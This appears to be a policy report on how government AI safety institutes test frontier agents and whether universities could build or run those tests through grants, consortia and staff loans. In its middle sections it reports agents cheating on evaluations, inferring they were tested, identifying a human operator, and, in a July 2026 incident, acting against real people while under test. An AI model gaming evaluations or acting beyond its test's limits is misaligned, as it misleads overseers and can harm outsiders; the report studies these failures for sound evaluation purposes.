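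Before the full test, staff have to make sure that the agent isn't failing for trivial reasons. This is part of elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance. The institutes ran trial versions on a separate development set of tasks, read the results, and adjusted the prompts and environments. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the tasks are kept separate because testers can overestimate an agent's ability if they tune it on the same tasks they score it on. The American institute also stopped agents from submitting a machine-learning solution until they had used a third of their messages, because an agent that gave up early would have looked weaker than it was.

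Elicitation can distort comparisons between models. The institutes tuned their scaffolds mainly for the two versions of Claude, so the OpenAI models might have done better with scaffolds tuned for them.

Staff then read the transcripts, the logs of what each agent did, because a pass rate doesn't explain why an agent failed. The British team found that some agents had discovered the secret text but submitted it in the wrong format, and it counted those attempts as successes. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cybench test with surprisingly low scores. The transcripts showed that the model was refusing some steps as too dangerous. A search for phrases such as "sorry" caught only some of the refusals, so anyone relying on it would still have underestimated the model.

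Faulty environments cause similar errors. In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* (July 2025), two models encountered technical bugs in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. A stronger model might have worked around the bugs, but the testers could not assume that every failure showed a lack of ability.

Transcripts can also show that an agent succeeded because it found the answer. Models may have seen public tasks during training, which is one reason to write private ones. Claude did slightly worse on the British institute's private hacking tasks than on its public ones, but there were too few tasks to tell whether training data was the cause.

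The last step is to report how uncertain the results are. The institutes calculated a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. On Cybench, the upgraded Claude succeeded in 26.5% of single attempts, with a standard error of 6.6 percentage points. The older version succeeded in 25.3%, so the test could not show which was better. Halving the error would take about 160 tasks instead of 40. Repeating the same 40 tasks would help much less, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks the testers chose. At the apprentice level, the gap between 36% and 29% is one task, five compared with four.

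The two institutes clearly stated the test's other limits. They had the model for a short time, tried few scaffold designs and spent much less than paying people to do the tasks would have cost, all of which could make the model look weaker than it was. They also warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether Claude was safe to release.

A university group that built question sets already knew how to choose tasks and keep development data separate from test data. Containers and scaffolds would have been new to many groups, but they are fairly ordinary software engineering. Elicitation was a bigger change, because academics who compare models usually test them all the same way, while a government tester wants to know the most that a particular model can do, even if finding out takes special effort.

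The deadlines were also unfamiliar. In October 2024, the British institute said its quickest round of tests took one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and the most thorough took several weeks.

### What universities had built, and when

In 2022, most language-processing groups tested models by asking them questions. Stanford's HELM project, published that November, was the most thorough example. But the models it tested only had to produce text for software to score, with no tools to use and no environment to act in.

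A smaller group of academics was already working on agents. In July 2022, researchers at Princeton published WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent had to find and buy a product matching a description. Three months later, researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, the basic agent loop that both institutes later used to test Claude.

ARC Evals, the testing project that became one of the British taskforce's first partners, had a different kind of experience, having tested an unreleased model for a dangerous ability. In early 2023 it tested whether GPT-4 and an early Claude could gain resources and copy themselves, and it published an account that March. Its staff supervised the agents closely and sometimes helped them, rather than running a large automated benchmark.

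| Published | Test | Main source | What the agent had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | WebShop | Princeton | Buy products in a simulated shop |
| March 2023 | Autonomy tests | ARC Evals | Gain resources and copy itself |
| June 2023 | InterCode | Princeton | Write code and commands, using feedback from running them |
| July 2023 | WebArena | Carnegie Mellon | Complete 812 tasks on working copies of websites |
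| August 2023 | AgentBench | Tsinghua | Work in eight environments, from databases to games |
| October 2023 | SWE-bench | Princeton and Chicago | Repair 2,294 real software faults |
| October 2023 | MLAgentBench | Stanford | Improve machine-learning programs |
| August 2024 | Cybench | Stanford | Solve 40 hacking challenges |

Judging by publication dates, university groups were about three months behind ARC Evals in mid-2023, since ARC Evals' account came out in March and InterCode in June. They may not have been behind in knowing how to build automated agent tests. ARC Evals was further ahead in testing for dangerous abilities, because the university benchmarks of 2023 covered ordinary work such as shopping, programming and using websites.

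The taskforce was recruiting through these months. In June 2023, it would have had few academic groups with agent experience to approach. By the end of October, it could have recruited from the teams behind five new benchmarks, whose lead authors were often doctoral students.

By late 2024 the gap in test design had mostly closed. The American institute tested Claude's hacking and machine-learning abilities with Cybench and MLAgentBench, which both came from Stanford. The British institute took its 15 public hacking tasks from a competition run by a laboratory at New York University. But it adapted eight of its 14 groups of software and reasoning tasks from METR, formerly ARC Evals, so it still relied heavily on the safety community for tests of autonomy.

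Other outside testers had not filled every gap either. In November 2024, UK AISI offered a bounty for new dangerous-capability tests and scaffolds, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*.

Inexperience with agents can explain the preference only if it counted against academics more than against the people who got the jobs. By February 2024, the British taskforce and institute had named seven people, none of whom was known mainly for testing agents. They included a cognitive neuroscientist and a specialist in AI governance. If the institute expected them to learn how to test agents, or to hire people who already knew, it could have expected the same of someone who had built HELM.

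Christiano, with his experience at ARC Evals, is the main exception. Some of the unnamed British staff may also have tested agents.

### Who made the tests in use by 2026

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026), which evaluates a Chinese model, is a better guide to what universities can now build. It combines 15 benchmarks into an overall score. Six of them, including Cybench, are older tests whose past results still help place models on the scale.

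| Benchmark | Type | Maker | Other university source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Agent | Carnegie Mellon | – |
| Cybench | Agent | Stanford | – |
| CVE-Bench | Agent | Illinois | – |
| Breakpoint | Agent | MIT | – |
| CTF-Archive | Agent | CAISI | Challenges from Arizona State's cybersecurity platform |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Agent | OpenAI | A checked selection from Princeton and Chicago's SWE-bench |
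| PortBench | Agent | CAISI | None |
| GPQA | Questions | New York University | – |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions | Waterloo | – |
| MMMLU | Questions | OpenAI | Translated from Berkeley's MMLU |
| SMT 2025 | Questions | CAISI | Stanford mathematics contest |
| PUMaC 2024 | Questions | CAISI | Princeton mathematics contest |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Questions | CAISI | None |
| FrontierScience | Questions | OpenAI | None |
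| Humanity's Last Exam | Questions | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | None |

University groups made six of the 15 benchmarks, including four of the seven agent tests. Two of the other three agent tests use university material, and the third, PortBench, has no obvious university source. Both hacking tests in CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, came from universities.

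This is strong evidence that academics can build agent tests good enough for government use. ExploitBench also shows that they can build them quickly enough. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) described the test on 15 May, and the centre had used it in a finished assessment by 8 July, less than eight weeks later.

ExploitBench tests agents on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. It uses 16 separate measures to record how far an agent gets, whereas many earlier tests recorded only success or failure. Software checks each measure, so the score doesn't depend on another AI model's judgement or on the agent's own account. Lee and Brumley also ran each model with different amounts of supporting software, which helped them separate the model's ability from the software's contribution.

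They also tested Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model under a collaboration agreement, so a university group can get such access. This case may not be typical, because Brumley also works at the security company Bugcrowd.

The table can't show that the same researchers could have run the tests inside a government institute. It lists only the benchmarks the centre used, not those it tried and rejected. It is also weak evidence about 2023, when several of these benchmarks did not exist.

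It also does not prove that the government should have hired the people who made these tests. The centre could use most of the tests at no cost to the institute because academics had published them.

The centre kept the most sensitive work in-house. It wrote private tests of whether attackers could take control of an agent and whether models would answer dangerous questions about hacking and biology.

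### What institute staff added

A published benchmark needs more work before it can serve as a government test. Britain's AISI says building its suites took "thousands of hours" of staff time. If the total were 5,000 hours, that would be about a year's work for three people, at 1,700 hours each. A university group could supply that much work, but only if its members could spend most of their time on it.

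Much of the extra work went into running different tests in the same way. The British institute's software for this, Inspect, handles the prompts, tools, agent loop and scoring, so a tester can change the model without rebuilding the test. The American institute moved Cybench and MLAgentBench into Inspect for its 2024 test of Claude, fixing bugs in some of the Cybench challenges. In 2026 it also rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect.

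In November 2024 the British institute added a free collection of ready-made tests to Inspect. A university group that designs a test in Inspect from the start can now save an institute this rebuilding work. In early 2023 there was no such common tool, so each group wrote its own software, and anyone who wanted to reuse a group's test had to learn that software.

The American centre built PortBench because public tests can make a model look better than it is. PortBench has agents rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, then runs hidden checks on the result. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, the gap was only six points, 75% against 81%. Training on public tasks could explain part of why the gap was smaller there, but the two tests also measure different skills.

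To make comparisons fairer, the centre gives every model the same token budget on most agent tests. It doesn't count all tokens equally, because an agent's scaffold sends much of the same text back to the model at every step. The formula is:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 1 million distinct tokens, but the scaffold sends it 10 million in total because many are repeated. Its weighted use is 200,000 + 230,000 + 200,000, or 630,000 tokens. That would fit within the centre's limit of 1 million for PortBench but exceed its limit of 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified.

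The centre also uses a statistical model to combine results from tests of different difficulty. Each AI model *i* has an ability *θᵢ*, and each task *j* has a difficulty *δⱼ*. The chance of success is:

*pᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI converts ability into points, and every 400 extra points make the odds of success ten times higher. In its May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI gave 1,260 points to GPT-5.5 and 800 to DeepSeek. On a task that GPT-5.5 solved half the time, DeepSeek would be expected to succeed about 7% of the time.

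A single score can hide important differences. DeepSeek beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but solved only 32% of the hacking tasks, against 46% for Opus. By July the centre was calculating a separate score for hacking. It had also chosen its benchmarks before seeing the DeepSeek results, so it could not have picked them to suit a particular conclusion.

Universities already had the expertise for this part of the work. The method comes from research on school and university exams, and language-processing researchers at the University of Massachusetts had applied it to their own tests by 2016. A group with that background could have given an institute better statistics from the start, even if the group had never run an agent.

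Institute staff also found flaws in the tests themselves. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe how the centre searched its old transcripts with an AI tool and checked the successful cases by hand. Agents had found the answer to one Cybench task in a configuration file that someone had left within their reach. On other Cybench tasks, GPT-5 found solutions online three times and OpenAI's o3 once. On five of 498 SWE-Bench Verified tasks, o4-mini's changes passed the automatic checks but did not properly fix the fault.

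Successful cheating was fairly rare, but attempts were much more common. As models improve, more of those attempts may work. In July 2026 the British institute reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

These problems don't show that academics build careless tests. It is unclear whether the exposed Cybench answer came from Stanford's version or from the centre's. AgentHarm, which British institute staff helped to write, had a similar fault. Its error messages contained the word "benchmark", from which a model could infer that it was being tested. Agent tests need repeated checking, whoever builds them, because a stronger model may exploit a weakness that earlier ones missed.

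Academics have since joined in this work. The guide by Dubois and colleagues has 20 authors, of whom three are at Princeton or Cambridge and the others include staff from both governments' institutes and METR. Its examples use Inspect Scout, a free tool for searching transcripts that the British institute built with Meridian Labs, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. In October 2026 the British institute added *Transect*, which turns a long transcript into a summary with links back to what the agent did. A university group can therefore learn much of this craft without working at an institute first.

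### Why the 2026 containment failures raised the standard

Testing an agent became riskier once models could do serious damage. An agent that fails to use a website is unlikely to hurt anyone outside the test, but a capable hacking agent with internet access could harm people and companies that aren't part of it. Anyone who runs such a test has to protect outsiders as well as measure the model accurately.

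The British institute learned this from the July 2026 incident, in which its test agents acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, and they did not break out of their containers. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Both measures had been common practice in this kind of test.

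The problem lasted from 25 to 28 July, when the institute's general security monitoring noticed unusual traffic and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute had no system for monitoring the test itself as it ran. Errors in the instructions also led some agents to treat the task as unsolvable within its intended limits. But these errors cannot be the whole explanation, because agents misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

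The investigation found no real-world harm. In several cases, though, this depended on someone outside the institute being alert, which testers cannot count on. In one case, a volunteer refused a malicious change to a piece of public software.

The institute has since required staff to justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in hacking tests. Keeping agents offline would be safer but could make a hacking test less realistic. The institute is also adding software that can block an agent during a run, and more checks that each task has a legitimate solution.

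In response to cheating, the American centre, CAISI, had already decided in late 2025 to run coding tests fully offline, and to let agents in hacking tests install software and visit only approved websites. Such measures are meant to keep answers out of a test, but they can also protect the public.

A container can leak information to an agent that never leaves it. In April 2026 the British institute reported that an agent in one of its test environments had worked out which organisation was running the test and identified a likely human operator. A university group would have to check what its own usernames, file names and other system details reveal.

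Staffing may be the hardest requirement for a university. A test that runs over a weekend needs someone who will notice a problem and has the authority to stop the test. A doctoral student running the test alone should not carry that responsibility. The university would also have to decide in advance who would contact affected companies and who would pay for any damage.

These requirements can't explain why few of the first recruits were academics, because the requirements came more than two years after those recruits. They also vary by test. A group can run a question set while meeting almost none of them, and can run an offline coding test with ordinary precautions. But before giving any university, company or institute the job of testing agents that hack with internet access and no filters, an official should ask for evidence of live monitoring and a rehearsed way to stop the test.

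## Paying universities through grants and consortia

Governments have given tens of millions of pounds to outside researchers working on AI safety, many of them at universities, but little of this money has paid for the tests that safety institutes run. The British institute, AISI, announced its first grants in May 2024, when it already had more than 30 technical researchers, so grants could not have replaced its first hires. Later grants could have paid for tests, but the government mostly asked for other work.

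### What universities have to deliver

A grant pays for a project that researchers propose. The funder chooses the subject, sets the application dates and picks the winners. The university then works to an agreed plan, and the funder's main means of control is the money.

The Alignment Project is the British institute's largest grant scheme. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), recipients report against milestones, typically have a monthly call with a researcher at the institute, and receive their money monthly in arrears. At the end they submit a report and their results, which can be papers, code or experiments. If they can't finish, the funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back. The university owns what it produces, but the funders get a free licence to use it.

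That licence would let the institute run a test that a grantee had built. But none of these duties requires the grantee to run the test when a company releases a new model. A group with a milestone due in June could reasonably refuse to spend May on an urgent request.

American agencies can also use a cooperative agreement, under which the agency takes a substantial part in the research, for instance by helping to plan experiments. This gives officials more influence over the timetable than a grant does. But federal law reserves grants and cooperative agreements for work whose main purpose is to support the recipient in serving the public. An agency that mainly wants to buy something for its own use is supposed to sign a procurement contract, so CAISI would normally need one to get a new hacking test for an assessment next month.

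A membership consortium requires the least from the agency running it. The US institute's consortium used cooperative research and development agreements, under which a federal laboratory may share staff, equipment and facilities with its partners but may not pay them. The agency organises the work, and the members contribute what they have agreed to. A university has to fund its researchers' time from other sources, so its researchers will usually put paid projects first.

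### What the British grants paid for

The UK technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced the Systemic Safety Grants at a summit in Seoul on 22 May 2024, with a budget of up to £8.5 million. In the government's announcement, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, she said that "evaluation systems for AI models" were already in place and that the next task was to make AI safe across society, which suggests the government thought its testing needs were met.

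The competition's definition of systemic safety also separated it from model testing. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) contrasts systemic safety, meaning the protection of society and its infrastructure, with model safety, which includes measuring what harm a model could do. For example, an eligible project might study how to stop fake images spreading on social media without testing the models that make them.

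The same document gives some support to the complaint that the institute had overlooked people. One aim of the grants was to fund "groups we have little awareness of or so far underestimated". These groups could be sociologists or hospital researchers as easily as benchmark builders, but the phrase suggests that the institute knew its network was too narrow.

The scheme's leaders came from universities. Summerfield led it with Shahar Avin, who was on secondment from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Avin is another academic who also belongs to the safety community.

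Universities led 17 of the 20 projects that the AI Security Institute chose for grants of up to £200,000 each, according to the list of winners in its *Strengthening AI resilience*. The institute received more than 300 applications. Over 150 outside reviewers helped cut these to 82, which an expert panel assessed before the institute chose the winners. The other three projects were led by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI; Newton's Tree, a health technology company; and the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator.

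Judging by their titles, only three of the projects were mainly about testing AI models or agents:

- an Oxford project on evaluating and certifying agents that operate a computer
- a King's College London project on how well groups of agents cooperate
- a Southampton-led project on whether models that analyse images can work out where someone took a photograph

If each of the three received the maximum, they would have cost £600,000, or 15% of the £4 million first phase. Titles are a crude guide, because a project on AI in hospitals or courts might also test models. But even by a generous count, most of the money would have gone to other research.

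Some of the money did go to the kind of academic discussed here. Adam Mahdi, who co-leads the Oxford project, studies whether benchmarks measure what their makers intend. Shay Cohen, who shared an Edinburgh award for work on how agents behave in games, is a language-processing researcher. These awards show that evaluation and language-processing researchers would apply for the institute's money and could win it. But the awards came more than a year after the taskforce made its first hires, so they aren't evidence that the government used such researchers early.

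The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, with £5 million for grants of £50,000 to £200,000, enough for 25 to 100 projects. Academic institutions and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply. This scheme was closer to testing. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* lists evaluations among the work the fund should support, and says the institute could apply grantees' research to "real world model testing". It is unclear how many of the projects produced a usable test.

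The Alignment Project is much bigger. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, even when nobody can check everything the systems do. The AI Security Institute launched the fund in July 2025 with £15 million from a group of governments, charities and companies. By February 2026, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so the average grant would be about £450,000 if the whole sum went to those projects.

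The announcement doesn't break down the winners by type of institution, but it describes three of them. LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, is building an AI system that checks its own hypotheses. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying which rules and incentives would keep AI systems under control. Two Stanford researchers want to make the results of training more predictable. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more projects: a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous system, and a study of the data needed to capture people's honest preferences.

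Universities lead four of these five projects, and none of the five is mainly about building a test. The institute and Stanford chose which projects to describe, so the other 55 may differ. The fund does invite work on tests. The AI Security Institute's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks for ways to assess AI on tasks that people can't easily mark, and to test models that might try to deceive the tester. Solving these research problems could improve government testing in a few years, whereas a bank of new hacking tasks would help immediately.

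In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that the fund's second round would open that summer. By August, the website for the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, without giving a reason, though the institute still expected to offer other academic grants. A university can't keep a software engineer on the payroll in the hope that a round will open, so such uncertainty is particularly bad for benchmarks, which need someone to maintain them.

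### The American and Canadian arrangements

The US institute launched its consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including companies, universities and non-profits. Its work included testing, with working groups on capability evaluation and red teaming. Stanford researchers belonged to it, and the institute later used two Stanford benchmarks, Cybench and MLAgentBench, to test Claude. The consortium probably had little to do with that choice, because MLAgentBench came out before the consortium existed and both benchmarks were public.

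NIST's cooperative agreement with Carnegie Mellon, announced in September 2024, comes closest to paying a university for government testing. It provides $6 million over five years, or $1.2 million a year, for a centre that works on how to measure AI systems and manage their risks. CAISI used a Carnegie Mellon test, ExploitBench, in July 2026, but the test may have been unrelated to the centre or its funding, so its use doesn't prove that the agreement worked.

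The US government was also funding language-processing academics before it had a safety institute. In May 2023 the National Science Foundation, in partnership with NIST, awarded $20 million over five years for TRAILS, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society. The University of Maryland leads it with George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell, and its director, Hal Daumé, is a language-processing researcher. TRAILS studies how to make AI trustworthy and how to involve the people AI affects. A group like this could have helped a safety institute design studies with human participants, but TRAILS did not mainly study dangerous capabilities.

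Canada chose CIFAR, a research organisation that already ran much of the country's AI funding, to distribute research money. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, reports that ten projects would each receive $100,000 for one year. Each grant could support up to two postdoctoral researchers, but it would barely cover two salaries, let alone the cost of long agent tests.

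The table compares these arrangements. The last column is weak evidence, because institutes keep some of their tests private and don't always disclose who built them.

| Arrangement | Money | Universities' part | Main purpose | Government use of a resulting test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | £4 million in the first phase | Lead 17 of 20 projects | Protecting society from AI risks | None known |
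| Challenge Fund | £5 million | Eligible; share unclear | Security and safety research, including evaluations | None known |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Lead at least four of 60 projects | Making AI do what people intend | None known |
| US consortium | No payment to members | Some of the 200-plus members | Shared methods and guidance | None known to come from the consortium |
| NIST–Carnegie Mellon centre | $6 million over five years | Host | AI measurement | Unclear |
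| TRAILS | $20 million over five years | Lead it | Trustworthy AI | None known |
| Canadian Catalyst Grants | C$1 million | Share unclear | AI safety research | None known |

This record provides little evidence about whether universities could build government tests on grant money, because most of the schemes didn't ask them to. Funders can request such work, however. The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies support, invited proposals on evaluating AI agents, among other subjects. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 winners, which shared more than $5 million. They include the California Institute of Technology and non-academic groups such as Apollo Research.

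### How long the grants took

The Frontier AI Taskforce hired its first team in the 11 weeks before its report of 7 September 2023. The Systemic Safety Grants took much longer. The dates below come mainly from *Systemic Safety Grants*, the AI Safety Institute's official notice to applicants.

| Step | Date | Weeks after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Minister announces the grants | 22 May 2024 | 0 |
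| Applications open | 15 October 2024 | 21 |
| Applications close | 26 November 2024 | 27 |
| Shortlisted applicants submit detailed budgets | 9 January 2025 | 33 |
| Planned start of projects | 5 February 2025 | 37 |
| Planned end of projects | February 2026 | 89 |

The planned start was therefore 37 weeks after the announcement, more than three times as long as the taskforce took to hire its first team. The real gap may have been longer, because the institute probably published its list of winners after the planned start date. The list uses the name AI Security Institute, which the institute adopted on 14 February 2025.

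If the taskforce had announced the same scheme on 22 June 2023, 11 weeks before its first progress report, the projects would have started in early March 2024. That was four months after the Bletchley summit, and the institute had already begun testing unreleased models. Even if applications had opened on the day of the announcement, the projects would have started in mid-October 2023, less than three weeks before the summit.

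But peer review caused only part of the delay. The government took 21 weeks to open applications, and Sunak called a general election on the day Donelan announced the scheme. A new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, launched it in October (UK government, *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*). The assessment took only ten weeks from the closing date to the planned start, including Christmas.

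The Challenge Fund was designed to be faster. Applicants could expect to wait two to four weeks for a first decision, spend about two weeks on a full proposal, and get an answer within another four, for a total of eight to ten weeks. At the launch, the UK government promised in *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund to* to announce successful projects within 12 weeks, about as long as the taskforce took to hire. Applications stayed open until 1 August, according to the notice on the public contracts register (AI Security Institute, 2025), so a group with an idea in June did not have to wait for another round.

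The Alignment Project fell behind schedule. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave 5 to 19 November 2025 as the dates for notifying applicants, 14 to 16 weeks after the launch. The government announced the winners on 20 February 2026, 29 weeks after the launch. Some winners may have heard earlier, but the public announcement came three months after the last planned date for decisions.

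A university may also need to hire people after it wins a grant. One applicant to the Alignment Project pointed out that starting within about two weeks of a decision left no time to recruit a researcher. The institute replied that applicants could include recruitment in their timetable. This avoids penalising the university, but the institute still has to wait for the hire. If hiring a postdoc took three months and the project then took six, the institute would get a finished test nine months after the award.

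The taskforce's 11 weeks also exclude the time its new staff needed to build tests. A fairer comparison would count the time from the decision to spend money to the first usable result. The taskforce planned to demonstrate its first results at the Bletchley summit, about 19 weeks after its chair began building the team. The Systemic Safety Grants had not yet opened for applications at that point.

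### Whether grants could replace staff

The two schemes with published totals together received more than 1,100 applications, though some people may have applied to both. They funded 80 projects, about 7% of the applications. Clearly, many academics who would not leave a university would accept government money to work on AI safety there.

But researchers who propose new research aren't offering to run the same tests on one model after another. The Alignment Project's guidance asks applicants to "go beyond incremental improvements to existing work". That requirement would be hard to meet with a proposal to repair and rerun an old benchmark, even if the work was useful to the institute. The funder has adopted the same preference for novelty that makes maintenance unrewarding in universities.

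Grants are good at covering a wide range of fields. The Systemic Safety Grants paid for work on telecoms networks, courts, self-driving cars and wearable devices, and an institute with about 100 technical staff could not employ specialists in all of them. The AI Security Institute writes in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that it deliberately chose research areas for the project that it thought the AI safety community underrated. A government that wants to test models in an unfamiliar field, such as law, could find help more easily through grants than through permanent jobs.

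Grants to universities save less money than they appear to. A one-year grant of £200,000 equals the salary and pension of about 1.6 institute researchers at the bottom of level 5, at £122,851 each. The same money may employ more people at a university, because doctoral students and postdocs earn less. But the grant also has to cover some of the university's overheads, whereas the figure for institute staff excludes their offices and computers.

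Grants also take up the time of the institute's own experts. For the Alignment Project, researchers at the institute spent three to four weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. If each of the 101 proposals took two days of a researcher's time, the total would be 202 days, nearly a full working year. Two hours a month on each of the 60 winning projects would then take about three-quarters of a full-time job. An institute with more than 100 technical staff can spare that much time, but it would have been a serious burden for the 23 it had in February 2024.

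A professor with a permanent job can publish an unwelcome result without risking a government career, but independence also depends on who provides the money. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all support the Alignment Project, whose guidance lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. That is a minor problem for work on a mathematical theory of training, but it would be a bigger one for a project to find weaknesses in those companies' models. The Systemic Safety Grants avoided this problem by using public money and outside reviewers.

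The strongest objection to grants is that new models have to be tested at short notice. The rules of the British schemes require meetings, reports and milestones, but they don't require anyone to be available when a new model appears. No grant competition could start and finish in the six days that the British institute took to publish its findings on Mythos, and a group that already had a grant would have to drop its planned work to test a new model.

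The objection applies more to running tests than to building them. A university would have to finish a grant-funded set of chemistry questions before the model arrived, but officials could award the grant without knowing which model the questions would test.

None of the British schemes promises grantees access to unreleased models, and most of the funded projects don't need it. The publication rules could be a bigger problem for projects that build tests. The Systemic Safety Grants require recipients to make every reasonable effort to share their findings with the public and to release any software under an open-source licence. These requirements are sensible for research, but they would ruin a test that has to stay private.

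The Alignment Project is more flexible because it decides publication restrictions case by case. A funder could let academics publish their method and a sample of the questions while the institute kept the remaining questions private. The academics would still get a paper, and the institute would have questions that models had not been trained on.

AISI already runs joint projects with academics, a simpler arrangement that could suit this work. The projects include agent tests and elicitation. Researchers can apply at any time of year with a CV, a list of publications and a 500-word proposal, then work out the details with institute staff. AISI offers funding only case by case, though, so a group that needs to hire an engineer can't count on it.

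An official who wanted tests from a university could combine the best features of these schemes. The call for proposals would have to stay open all year, as AISI's does, and require a finished test that runs in Inspect. The funding would also have to cover repairs after the first paper, because otherwise the institute would be left with a test that nobody at the university had time to fix.

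## Borrowing university staff and contracting university-run centres

Unlike a grant, a staff loan or a contract with a standing university-run centre gives an institute a claim on researchers' time when a new model arrives. Neither requires an academic to give up a permanent post. The US government already uses both on a large scale, though mostly for other kinds of research.

### Borrowing people

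The best-known British case is Yarin Gal, who kept his Oxford post while directing the taskforce's research. Christ Church, Oxford, where he was tutorial fellow in computer science, announced the appointment in *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce*. The terms are not public, so it is unclear how he divided his week between the two jobs or who paid for each part.

This gave the taskforce an established researcher and a link to his Oxford colleagues. A part-time appointment suits directing research better than running tests, because a professor with teaching duties can review a test plan between classes but can't spend ten days in a row reading transcripts from a model about to be released. A part-time director may also face a conflict of interest when their university applies to the institute for funding, so someone else should decide on those applications.

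In a British secondment, the university usually keeps paying the researcher and the government department reimburses it. The institute directs the work. Civil service rules let departments take secondees without an open competition, normally for up to two years. A secondee needs the same vetting as an employee to see the same material. Shahar Avin, from Cambridge, was one secondee.

A secondment protects an academic's career, but it usually means giving up the pay rise of a government job. The lecturer on £60,000 from the earlier example costs a university £68,700 including pension. The institute could borrow that person for a year for about £54,000 less than it would pay a new recruit at level 5, before payroll taxes and overheads. The lecturer's pay would not rise, so the institute might have to add an allowance. It should also pay for someone to teach the lecturer's courses, because otherwise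 the head of department has a good reason to refuse.

In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and some non-profits. A loan can last two years and be extended by up to two more. The agency and the university negotiate who pays, and the agency may cover a salary above the federal scale. The National Science Foundation has long relied on professors on these loans to help run its grant programmes.

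On an IPA loan, an American full professor earning about $249,000 with summer pay would not have to accept CAISI's salary ceiling of about $197,000, and could return to a tenured job if the centre ran out of money. But the Act excludes students employed as research or teaching assistants, who do much of the work on benchmarks. Rob Reich was on leave from Stanford when he advised the American institute, but it is unclear whether the Act covered him.

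NIST has a different route for students and recent graduates, the Professional Research Experience Program (PREP). When a NIST scientist has a project and money for a researcher, NIST works with a participating university, under a five-year cooperative agreement, to advertise the job. The university employs the researcher, who works at the NIST laboratory as a guest. For graduate students, the NIST sponsor also pays tuition.

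Some of these jobs are close to AI testing. *NIST PREP Research Associate in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Robotics Engineering*, an advert from the university consortium SURA, offers $75,000 to $85,000 for building software and running experiments for NIST's evaluations of generative AI. The University of Maryland's *Postdoctoral researcher* advert offers up to $105,000, one and a half times what new computing PhDs expect to earn as postdocs, for developing ways to test AI in robots. The duties include publishing in journals. Both jobs are in parts of NIST other than CAISI, which could presumably recruit in the same way.

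PREP jobs can be short: Morgan State University advertised one that it expects to last a year, with an extension if there is money. A researcher could build a good test in that time, but someone else would have to maintain it afterwards.

PREP could also give CAISI access to foreign researchers, whom CAISI's own job adverts exclude. The SURA advert lists US citizenship only as a preference. But early in 2026, Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* reported that NIST planned new limits on foreign researchers. Boulder Reporting Lab's *Representatives press NIST for answers on limits to international researchers* (2026) described a cap on their laboratory access through PREP and a separate rule against after-hours access for non-citizens. In March, the same outlet reported that NIST's acting director had told staff there was no ban and no mandatory time limit. If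 the after-hours rule still applies, a foreign researcher could not supervise an agent test from the building overnight.

NIST has experience working with visitors. Its two main campuses have about 3,360 employees and 4,140 visiting associates, according to Physics Today, though only some of the associates come through PREP.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who directs the work | How long it lasts | What the person may see |
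|---|---|---|---|---|
| British secondment | Usually the university, which the department reimburses | The institute | Normally up to two years | The same as staff with the same vetting |
| Gal's directorship | Terms not public | Gal, as research director | Terms not public | Probably unreleased models, given his role |
| IPA loan | Negotiable | The federal agency | Two years, plus up to two more | Depends on clearance and the developer's terms |
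| PREP | NIST, through the university | The NIST sponsor | Often one year, sometimes longer | Depends on the guest agreement and the project |
| FFRDC | The agency that commissions the work | The agency sets the aims and the centre plans the research | Agreements of up to five years, renewable | Classified and company data, with clearance |

### Laboratories that universities run for the government

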